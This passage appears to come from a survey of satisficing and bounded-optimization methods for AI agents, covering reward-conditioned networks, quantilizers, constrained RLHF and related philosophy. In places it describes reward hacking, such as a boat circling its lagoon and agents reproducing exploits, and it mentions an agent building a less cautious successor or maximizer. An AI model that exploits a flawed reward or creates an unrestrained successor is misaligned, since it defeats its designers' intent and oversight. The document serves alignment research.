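and train a transformer to predict each action from the items before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The network sees up to the last 50 steps, depending on the task. For actions that are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. The test procedure is the countdown above, except that the network receives the current time step instead of the number of steps left.

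Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on fixed records, with no further practice. Across nine combinations of simulated walking robots and datasets, it scored 74.7 on average, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Conservative Q-learning, a strong standard method that learns to predict returns, scored 63.9, and plain imitation of all the records scored 46.4. On four Atari games, with 1 percent of the usual data, the Decision Transformer was competitive with conservative Q-learning on three and far behind on the fourth.

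The Decision Transformer's advantage was largest when the reward came late. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to open a door two rooms later, and it gets a reward only at the door. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for conservative Q-learning. The labels explain much of this gap, because every action in a successful episode is labeled 1, including picking up the key, whereas the standard method has to pass information about the reward back one step at a time.

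Some of the Decision Transformer's performance comes from selecting good episodes rather than from the return input. Chen and colleagues tested this by training an agent to imitate only the best tenth of the recorded data, without a return input. This agent averaged 56.7 across eight robot datasets, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. It did worse than the Decision Transformer on all four Atari games tested, where data was scarcer. If data is plentiful and the user always wants a high return, copying the best episodes may work just as well. The return input is more useful to someone who wants different levels of return at different times.

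### What its proponents like about it

The first advantage is that training is ordinary supervised learning. Many standard methods train a network partly on its own predictions of later reward, so the answers it should give keep changing as it learns, which can make training unstable. Here the network trains on recorded actions and their labels, which don't change. Any stretch of an episode can serve as an example, so there are also many examples to train on. Schmidhuber calculates that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

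Chen and colleagues offer another reason, similar to the worry about proxies. They conjecture that standard methods go wrong on fixed records because those methods optimize against a learned estimate of future reward and exploit its errors. The Decision Transformer doesn't search for actions that make such an estimate large, so it has less opportunity to exploit the errors. However, this only addresses errors in the agent's predictions. If the reward itself is flawed, an episode that exploited it goes into the record with a high label, and an agent asked for a high return may reproduce it. For example, an agent trained on episodes of OpenAI's boat circling in its lagoon may learn to circle when asked for a high score.

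The main attraction for anyone who wants an agent to stop at a level is that one network covers many levels, so a user can lower the target without retraining. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on a spacecraft-landing task. They asked a trained agent for a wide range of returns and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested returns and the average returns it achieved. This is encouraging, but some of their other agents failed to produce very low returns on request, and returns can correlate closely with the targets without matching them. *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (2025) takes the idea further with a network that receives the desired return and outputs a complete policy for it.

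The input can also express more than a single number. Schmidhuber suggests commands that specify things such as how much time and energy to use, or where the agent should end up. He also suggests a switch that changes "obtain this much" to "obtain more than this". To train the agent to use it, the developer turns the switch on and labels past actions with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward they earned. In the terms used here, the switch turns an aspiring agent into a satisficer. Many more episodes satisfy a minimum than an exact amount, so the policy spreads its probability over more ways of acting.

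In practice, it is difficult to get the network to use its target at all. Srivastava and colleagues found that simply appending the target to the description of the state gave very inconsistent results, and Kumar and colleagues found the same. Both groups instead used the target to multiply signals inside the network, so that the network could not easily ignore it.

### Most users ask for the maximum

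Although the method could support moderate targets, researchers have mostly used it to get as much reward as possible. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, explains that at test time the input is "simply set to the maximum reward". The original papers did much the same:

- Schmidhuber suggests requesting a known upper bound, or twice the highest return so far.
- Srivastava and colleagues keep only the best episodes in the record. During training they request between the average return of the top few and one standard deviation above it, and for evaluation they request that average. They acknowledge that the agent may then stop obeying requests for low returns.
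- Kumar and colleagues evaluate at one standard deviation above the mean of a distribution of requests that itself drifts upward.
- Chen and colleagues request either the highest return in the record or five times that for Atari, and roughly an expert's return for most of the robots. For one robot they chose half the expert's return, because it performed better.

Kumar and colleagues even derive their method from a maximization problem. They ask for the highest expected return $Z$, subject to a limit on how far the new distribution of episodes $\tau$ may move from the old one, $p_\mu$. The solution splits into two parts:

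$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}.$$

The network handles the first part, acting as the agent did in past episodes with return $Z$. The second part chooses which returns to request and favors high ones, more strongly when $\beta$ is small. For the three days in the orchard, with returns of 8, 16 and 28 and $\beta = 8$, the share of requests for 28 apples rises from a third to 77 percent. Only the choice of requests pushes the agent toward more reward, and someone can replace it with a fixed moderate request without changing the network.

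Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a related result for the simpler case in which each episode either succeeds or fails and the network imitates only the successes. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the record, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\;\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the old policy chose equally often between two actions that succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 40 percent. The better action accounts for three quarters of the successes. The new policy therefore takes that action 75 percent of the time and succeeds 50 percent of the time, a relative gain of 25 percent. Russo shows that this policy maximizes a first-order estimate of the success rate, subject to a limit on how far it departs from the old policy. The limit depends on how much the choice of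 action affected success in the record, not on a value the developer sets, so the policy changes little when the actions have similar success rates. With rates of 49.5 and 50.5 percent, for example, one round of imitation closes only 1 percent of the gap to always choosing the better action.

Imitating the successes is thus a cautious kind of maximization. Developers can apply it to returns by counting every episode above some threshold as a success. In Russo's simulated example, raising the threshold speeds up improvement at first, but a threshold that is too high favors actions that are usually poor and occasionally lucky. The theorem explains what happens when people use the method to get more, which is what they usually want. It does not cover a request for exactly 16 apples when 28 are available.

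### Language models with a score in the prompt

The same idea works for text if the developer puts the score into the prompt. *Quark* (2022) adds one new token for each reward level to a language model's vocabulary and puts one of these tokens before the prompt. Its applications include making a model's output less toxic.

SteerLM uses several scores at once. In the version described in *HelpSteer* (2023), a separate model first rates existing answers from 0 to 4 on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's ratings, so that a user can later request, say, a very helpful answer of medium length. For an attribute like verbosity, the best level is often in the middle, as in the body mass example from SatisfIA.

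SteerLM shares the weakness of the loss above. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training doesn't enforce that the answers have the requested attributes. The revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the original model and uses a model that predicts attributes to judge how well each answer fits the request. A further round of training then pulls the language model toward the distribution of answers that fit.

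Few researchers have taken up these methods. *Scaling Multimodal Search and Recommendation with Small Language Models* (2025) applies upside-down reinforcement learning to controlled text generation and describes the technique as not widely explored in language-model training. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which covers making models controllable from pretraining onward, uses SteerLM's format of listing attributes with levels as a baseline.

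### Reward tokens in the service of maximization

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reward tokens for a different purpose. It trains language models to call software tools over several turns, for example to find a file, move it and search it. The reward is 1 if the model makes all the essential calls and leaves the system in the right state, and 0 otherwise.

Their starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. For each prompt, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, and each attempt with reward $R_j$ gets the score

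$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of five attempts succeed, the successes score about 1.22 and the failures about −0.82. If all five succeed or all five fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when earlier training on expert examples has left the model making nearly the same attempt each time.

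Zhong and colleagues address this in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, with a token in the prompt that marks each as high or low reward. Then they run GRPO with groups of five attempts, choosing each attempt's token by a fair coin toss. All five attempts get the same token only one time in sixteen, so most groups contain some attempts that aim to succeed and some that imitate failures. At test time they always use the high token.

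The table gives the percentage of 80 test tasks that each model solved.

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25 | 0.00 |
| Expert examples only | GRPO | 48.75 | 35.00 |
| Expert examples only | GRPO with tokens | 46.25 | 35.00 |
| Labeled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75 | 46.25 |
| Labeled successes and failures | GRPO with tokens | 85.00 | 48.75 |

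The full method did best on both models, but most of the gain came from the first stage. With that stage in place, adding tokens to GRPO raised the number of solved tasks by nine on Qwen and by only two on LLaMA, which could easily be noise. The first stage also involved more training than the baseline, with five passes over 1,440 examples instead of two over 720, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

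The training logs for Qwen support Zhong and colleagues' explanation. During training, the randomness of the model's choices fell by about half while its reward rose, so the extra variety within groups probably did not come from more random behavior.

The low token doesn't serve as a target in this method, because an attempt made under it still gets a reward of 1 for success. GRPO therefore pushes the model to succeed whichever token it is given. Only the KL penalty, which holds the model near its first-stage behavior, helps preserve the difference between the two tokens. Training an agent to stop at a requested level would require rewarding it for matching the request.

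## The case for maximizing within limits

SatisfIA's planner and the reward-conditioned network both need someone to specify a target level. Other researchers let the agent seek a higher score but restrict how it does so, so that it can still find good solutions that nobody thought to request.

The KL penalty is the most common restriction, but it sets no firm limit on any single output. The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty is

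$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward model scores one answer $10\beta$ higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This happens even if the higher score is an error. Researchers have therefore looked for firmer limits, or for limits that account for where the score stops being reliable.

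### Sampling from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. The designer chooses a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, as measured by $\gamma$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, since the score steers the agent toward good outcomes and the base distribution steers it away from bizarre ways of getting them.

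The method limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$ that the score misses. An action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, and every other action gets probability zero. The expected harm is therefore

$$\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top }q}\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_{a}\gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

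The inequality holds because adding the remaining actions back can only increase the sum. With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most 10 times what it would be if the agent imitated the base distribution, and with $q=0.01$ it is at most 100 times.

Suppose the orchard's owner records how experienced pickers work. Their methods yield between 0 and 100 apples a day, with all yields in that range equally common, and do an average of half an apple's worth of damage to the trees each day.

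| Fraction $q$ | Average apples | Harm, at worst | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the pickers) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice here is $q=0.1$. Being ten times more selective adds only 4.5 apples and multiplies the possible harm by ten, so the owner's guarantee is no better than with plain imitation. The worst case occurs when all the harm comes from the highest-scoring methods. This is quite plausible when the score is flawed, because methods that exploit the flaw tend to score well.

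Taylor proved that the agent gets the highest expected score possible without making any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. *When to use quantilization*, a post that restates Taylor's results, explains that this cap matters because all the hidden harm might come from a single action, which a rule without the cap could greatly favor. An agent that maximizes a mixture of score and familiarity also has this problem, because it tends to settle on a single action.

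Besides a small $c$, the guarantee requires that hidden effects are only ever harmful. According to *When to use quantilization*, if hidden losses are limited in size and hidden gains are not, the agent might as well maximize or imitate, depending on the numbers. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitation has a guarantee. The pickers' hidden harm might be small on average only because some of them do a lot of unrecorded good, such as treating diseased trees. A quantilizer could drop those pickers and keep the harmful ones.

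Choosing the base distribution is also difficult. If a task requires a strategy that people would find once in a million tries, $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound on harm grows about a million-fold. The base distribution can also get worse once people know about the rule. A discussion below the post gives the example of choosing a teacher at random from those whose students score above some threshold. This works if the pool contains only a limited amount of teaching to the test, but teachers who know the rule may all start doing it.

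MIRI also mentions the worry that an agent looking for a good-enough option might build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times as likely to do this as the base distribution is. Taylor's bound therefore keeps some drastic actions unlikely even if nobody thought to forbid them, provided that people almost never take them.

Few experiments have tested quantilizers themselves. Chen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate only the best tenth of episodes, which made it roughly a quantilizer with $q=0.1$. However, its tasks measured performance on a sound reward, so the results provide no evidence about harm.

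*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes a related case, in which some states show the agent a false reward. A quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt, for which the paper's formula sets $\delta$ at 0.9. If at least 1,000 states pass this threshold, no more than a tenth of them can be corrupt, so the agent's true reward averages at least $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. A maximizer goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt and have a true reward of 0. The quantilizing agent is safe only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones among those with high observed rewards, and if it can visit every state without coming to harm.

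### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's bound applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with $q=0.1$, it can make some sequences of ten actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Ten trades that each look normal could then together crash a market. MIRI reports that Taylor found that standard quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

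If the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, the bound applies step by step and the total stays within $1/q$ times the base level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks under a similar assumption, and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the task. The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans, which restores the factor of $1/q$ for the whole episode but requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

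### Stopping each reward where it stops helping

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that people trust, but its designers don't need to know the score at which the reward becomes misleading. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead measure the level at which the reward stops tracking quality, which they call the *proxy point*, and then train the model to reach that level and go no further.

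They tested the idea by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person actually wrote, and the other reward is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent, such as asking a question, in both lines, and 0 otherwise. They estimated true quality by averaging six other measures of word overlap and diversity. When they trained the model to maximize either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this average rose at first and then fell.

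Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original model $\pi_0$, on condition that each reward $i$ has an average $J_i$ equal to its proxy point $\theta_i$. To enforce the condition, they give each reward an adjustable weight $\xi_i$, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\xi)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i \xi_i\,\big(J_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big).$$

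Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase $\mathcal L$ with the current weights. The other changes the weights with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\xi_i\leftarrow\xi_i-\eta\,\big(J_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big).$$

Suppose the proxy point for intent is 0.48. If the model's average is 0.40, the weight rises by $0.08\eta$, and the next policy update emphasizes intent more. If the average is 0.52, the weight falls by $0.04\eta$. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the intent score down. Moskovitz and colleagues pass the weights through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1, because large swings made training unstable.

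They compared several versions, all using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | What training maximizes | Condition on each reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | None | Less stable in longer training |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the proxy points, with fixed weights | None beyond the objective | Worse than the best two |
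| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | At most the proxy point | Stayed below the points; unstable |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At least the proxy point | Second best; intent overshot |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Equal to the proxy point | Best by a small margin |

All-PPO most literally maximizes reward up to a limit, and it did worse than the other two constrained methods. In the best-performing method, reward beyond the proxy point has no added value. This method behaves like an aspiring agent with respect to both rewards, and it maximizes similarity to the original model. PPO-SAT uses a target-matching loss, the squared distance from each proxy point. Its weaker result may come more from its fixed weights than from its targets.

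Moskovitz and colleagues found the proxy points in two ways. In the first, they trained several models on one reward or the other, recorded both rewards and the quality measure during training, and fitted a smooth surface to the results. Its highest point gave the thresholds, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Because the rewards are correlated, these joint thresholds differ from the ones found by examining each reward alone, and they worked better. Setting the thresholds 10 percent too low gave fast early progress but lower final quality, while setting them 10 percent too high let the model push the rewards past their useful range.

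The second way takes only one training run. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum without needing slopes:

1. Start with three pairs of thresholds near the original model's scores.
2. Train the model toward each pair and measure its quality there.
3. Replace the worst pair with a new one on the far side of the better two, or closer to them if that fails.
4. Repeat, spending at most an eighth of the training budget on any pair.

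This method reached strong performance with much less total training than the methods that needed several runs. It also beat PPO when Moskovitz and colleagues added a third reward. They caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the starting pairs may already have included a good pair.

Both methods require some measure of true quality during training, either human ratings or a substitute. The experiment provides little evidence about human ratings, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality measure so that it would fall when the model pushed either reward too far. The thresholds also apply to averages over all prompts, so a model could meet them exactly while exploiting the reward on some prompts and doing badly on others.

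### When the score stays put and quality does not

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, repeated the method in a more realistic setting. They trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against learned reward models of three sizes. A larger reward model, which had produced the labels for the smaller ones, served as the measure of true quality. They looked for the proxy point in several runs and used the most conservative one.

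The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but true quality kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show where over-optimization begins. This makes sense, since many policies have the same average score and some are much better than others. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied more unpredictably than under any other method they tested.

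These results come from researchers proposing a competing method, and they changed some details, such as how they bounded the weights. But the problem they describe does not depend on those details, because a fixed score can guarantee a fixed quality only if the relation between the two stays the same as the model changes.

Their own method limits which answers the model can search but does not cap the score. They train one network both to score answers and to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers the reward model learned from. The method treats any token with a predicted probability below 0.0001 as unfamiliar and gives it a very low value. Training then maximizes reward over the familiar answers.

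Dai and colleagues tested whether familiarity matters by checking how often the reward model agreed with the larger model on which of two answers was better. In three runs, it agreed on 72 to 76 percent of pairs whose answers contained only familiar tokens and 58 to 62 percent of pairs with unfamiliar ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their method also achieved the highest true quality. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, the model trained with their method beat the starting model 62 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for ordinary PPO.

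Inside the familiar region, however, the model still maximizes a reward that is wrong about roughly one pair in four. That region includes any flaw the reward model learned from its training data and any exploit made of ordinary words. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. They also note that when a prompt is itself unfamiliar, the reward model may be unable to judge any answer reliably.

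### Floors for secondary goals

A developer can also set a level for some goals and maximize another. SITAlign, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces and bases explicitly on Simon's satisficing, maximizes a primary reward such as helpfulness while keeping other rewards above a floor. It works while the model writes, so users can change the floor without retraining. For each next token, the program

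1. takes ten likely candidates from the original model,
2. estimates the final scores that each would lead to, by sampling complete answers,
3. computes Lagrange multipliers that raise the weight of any goal in danger of missing its floor, and
4. picks a token at random, favoring those with high weighted scores.

The multipliers work like those of Moskovitz and colleagues, but the program has to find new ones for every token. Repeated updates would be too slow, so it computes them in one step with an approximate formula.

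The evidence for having a floor comes from a test of harmlessness. Scores from the harmlessness reward model ranged from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. With a floor of −12, SITAlign beat multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted combination of rewards, by 22.3 percent in win-tie rate for helpfulness. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons with a baseline answer that GPT-4 judged to be a win or a tie. When the floor was on humor, the gain in helpfulness was about 10 percent.

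Multi-objective decoding scored higher on harmlessness, so SITAlign's gain partly reflects a different tradeoff between the two goals. That tradeoff is good if answers above the floor are harmless enough. But GPT-4 helped set the floor and also judged the results, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both. The floor also applies to an expected score, so a few harmful answers can get through if the rest score well. Even among answers scoring above −12, up to a tenth were harmful.

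SITAlign puts no ceiling on helpfulness. If the helpfulness reward is higher for confident but false answers, for example, SITAlign will favor them as long as they count as harmless. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies a floor to models that reason in writing about text and images. It addresses the problem that training models to reason better can make them less safe. On one set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 69 percent of the time against a model called R1-Onevision and 19 percent of the time against the model it was built from.

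Their program, SafeThink, scores each step of the model's reasoning for safety. If a step scores below the threshold, the program discards it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and has the model try again. The phrase has to raise the chance of a safe step while changing the model's behavior as little as possible. Without the phrase, even the best of 20 attempts scored below the threshold, because the model hardly ever produced a safe step by itself.

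SafeThink reduced the success rate of attacks on R1-Onevision to under 6 percent, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The same kind of intervention lowered another model's accuracy on mathematical questions only from 65.2 to 65.0 percent.

Ghosal and colleagues found that safety levels off above the threshold, where GPT-4 judged about 90 percent of answers to be safe. They take this as a reason not to push the score higher. The plateau shows that more optimization would bring little benefit, but also that a higher threshold would not catch the remaining 10 percent, because the score can't identify them. A developer who needs fewer failures therefore needs a better safety score.

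SafeThink itself does not maximize anything. When the safety score is high enough, it leaves the model alone, along with any reward-exploiting habits unrelated to safety that the model picked up in training.

### An agent with little left to gain

All these methods need someone to choose a distribution, a threshold or a region beforehand. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a theoretical agent that becomes cautious because of its own experience. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers give it initial beliefs that allow for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it does familiar things. If it tries something new, it has very little to gain and can't rule out a reward of $-L$.

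Suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.9 and considers a new scheme that might give it 1 forever. If the worst outcome it considers possible is 0 forever, the scheme is worthwhile at any risk below 10 percent. With $L=999$, the expected value of the scheme is $1-1000p$, where $p$ is the risk of the worst outcome, so the agent accepts only if $p$ is below 0.01 percent.

The agent hands control to a *mentor*, a person or a trusted AI system, whenever even its best option has an expected value of −1 or lower, measured as a discounted average of future rewards. With $L=999$, a risk of 0.2 percent is enough to trigger this. The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn strategies it would not have tried by itself. The chance of starting such a period at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which falls to 1 percent by the millionth step.

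Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing share of steps. They also prove a safety result about events that a computer program can recognize. If the shortest such program for an event has $K$ bits, and

$$L\ge 2^{K+C}$$

for a fixed constant $C$, the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it.

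The proof relies on the agent's initial beliefs, which include every environment that a program can simulate and give more weight to shorter programs. One of these environments behaves exactly like the real one until the event first occurs, and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. The agent cannot have seen evidence against this environment, because the event has never happened. If the event is simple to describe, this environment has enough weight to make the agent hand over control.

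Each extra bit in the description doubles the $L$ that the guarantee requires. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an $L$ of more than $10^{30}$, and an agent with an $L$ that large would be extremely timid. The limit may therefore fail to prevent harm that builds up gradually or has no short description. It may also fail to prevent harm that the mentors cause themselves, since the guarantee weakens each time the event occurs.

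In familiar situations, the agent maximizes expected reward without restriction. If it has already collected high rewards by exploiting a flaw, that exploit counts as safe. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that it might be unable to achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but have not tested this. They also warn that the agent might create a less cautious successor. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

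## The case for maximizing and improving the reward

The methods described so far leave the reward as it is and restrain the agent. Other researchers would rather correct the reward and let the agent keep maximizing it, partly because they doubt that aiming at a target is an alternative to maximizing.

### Is a target just another thing to maximize?

We can describe an agent that aims for a return of $t$ as one that maximizes $-|G-t|$, which is highest when its return $G$ equals $t$. Likewise, a satisficer that scores 1 when $G\ge N$ and 0 otherwise maximizes its chance of a return of at least $N$. On this view, the debate is only about which function an agent should maximize.

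SatisfIA's reply is its definition of a maximizer, which requires an actual search and excludes functions fitted to the behavior afterwards. Heitzig shows how easy such functions are to construct. Take any deterministic program that turns an input $x$ into an output $P(x)$, and let

$$f(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=P(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whatever the program does, its output maximizes $f$. By this standard, a robot that idles all day maximizes idleness. Because we derive $f$ from the program's behavior, it can't help us predict what the program will do with a new input.

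This refutes the claim that every agent is a maximizer in some interesting sense, but not the argument about distance. A designer can write down $-|G-t|$ before the agent exists and give it to a standard training algorithm. Moskovitz and colleagues did roughly this in PPO-SAT, using the squared distance from each proxy point. An agent that searches for the highest value of such a function is a maximizer by SatisfIA's own definition.

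A better reply is that the two descriptions fit different agents once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the target in the two-round orchard is 6 apples. The aspiring agent accepts a coin toss between picking by hand once (4 apples) and picking by hand twice (8 apples), because the average is 6, but it rejects either policy alone. No agent that maximizes an expected score can have these preferences. The expected score of the toss is the average of the two policies' scores, so if the toss has the highest possible score, both policies must have it too. This is true for any score that depends only on what happens in the orchard.

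The function $-|J(\pi)-t|$ does match the aspiring agent, but it scores policies rather than outcomes. SatisfIA's ban, as Jacobs states it, covers only functions of the state or history of the world, so the project never ruled out this kind of function.

Preferring a coin toss to both of its results violates an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Critics of such preferences warn that a trader could exploit anyone who has them. Heitzig, writing about people, replies that this works only on someone who always acts on their preferences like an automaton, but a computer program fits that description better than a person does. However, Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that an AI system could satisfy all the axioms and still kill everyone, because they require only that its preferences be coherent.

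It is also doubtful that an agent's procedure for choosing actions is what makes it dangerous, since two agents that act alike do the same damage. Suppose the orchard robot finds an axe and can fell a tree for 40 apples. A robot that maximizes the count will do it. A robot that maximizes $-|G-6|$ won't, because 40 is far from 6. The aspiring agent might, since felling the tree with probability 15 percent and otherwise idling gives an average of 6. Here the distance maximizer is safer than the aspiring agent, which doesn't maximize. But the distance maximizer has its own weakness, because it always gains from making its result more certain.

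The definition is also hard to apply to trained networks. Heitzig distinguishes improving a score from optimizing it. Two agents that keep outdoing each other need not approach any maximum. If the $n$th improvement is $2^{-n}$, for example, the improvements add up to only 1. But reinforcement learning also works by small improvements and usually stops well short of the best possible score, and it still produced the boat that circled in a lagoon.

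So the formal argument is partly right, but it gives little support for maximizing the apple count. Even if aiming at a target is just maximizing another function, that function may be better than the count.

### Turning down something better

A more direct objection is that nobody should take less when they could have more just as easily. Simon's house seller had a reason to settle, because a better offer might never come. In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), a two-part exchange, the philosophers Michael Slote and Philip Pettit debated a case without that uncertainty. Suppose a seller who would have been content with $15,000 has two equally convenient offers at the same time, one of $16,000 and one of $25,000. Slote held that it can be reasonable to take the lower one. Pettit replied that being good enough is no reason to prefer it, since the higher offer is also good enough and is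 better. He did not object to people settling for less for a further reason, such as the effort of searching.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, had hoped that satisficing would make their theory less demanding, because if morality requires only a good enough result, people don't have to give up everything for the best one. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, examines several versions of the idea and argues that they all allow people to prevent a better outcome in order to bring about a worse one. Suppose the required level is saving ten lives, and a ship is about to rescue twelve people from a raft. If someone radios false directions and the ship reaches only ten of them, the result still meets the level, so the theory permits the call. Bradley argues that the problem remains even in versions that account for the agent's personal sacrifice.

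The objection is even more serious for an agent with an exact target. If the wind drops 12 apples into the basket and the robot's target is 6, a satisficer may tip some out, but an aspiring agent must do so at least some of the time. A target range with a high upper end avoids most such cases. Limiting what the robot does to the trees, rather than the total number of apples, would be better still, and is closer to what SatisfIA's safety criteria do.

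The usual justifications for human satisficing also apply poorly to machines. Psychologists have found that people who habitually look for the best option tend to be less happy, and a morality that always demands the best can exhaust people, but neither is an obvious reason to limit software. Defenders of maximizing add that a sensible maximizer accounts for the time and effort of searching, so it too stops when further search isn't worthwhile. Some goals also have no natural stopping point. For example, if 10,000 people are being tortured, saving the last hundred matters as much as saving the first hundred.

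All of this assumes that the ranking of options is correct. If 24 apples in the basket are worse for the orchard than 8, the owner has the kind of further reason that Pettit accepts. A supporter of maximization can grant this and argue that we should change a score that ranks the options wrongly.

### When maximizing a flawed score must fail

Using targets would rarely be worthwhile if maximizing a proxy did harm only under unusual conditions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to look for the conditions under which it does harm. In the model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force tradeoffs between them. The proxy counts only some of these attributes.

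Their example is a system that decides which posts people see. Its designers care about advertising income, meaningful interactions, variety and the health of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the constraint is

$$s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2\le 100 .$$

The proxy counts only income and interactions. Suppose these two attributes start at 3 each, the other two start at 6 each, and none can fall below 0. The system then raises income and interactions equally, first with spare resources and then with resources taken equally from the other two attributes.

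| Each counted attribute | Each uncounted attribute | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, then falls below where it started. The fall gets steeper toward the end, where gaining the last 1 percent of the proxy score lowers utility by almost 2 units.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes. They acknowledge that the final state may not be bad. For example, if the included attributes start at 2 and the omitted ones at 4, the designers' utility rises from 12 to 14.1.

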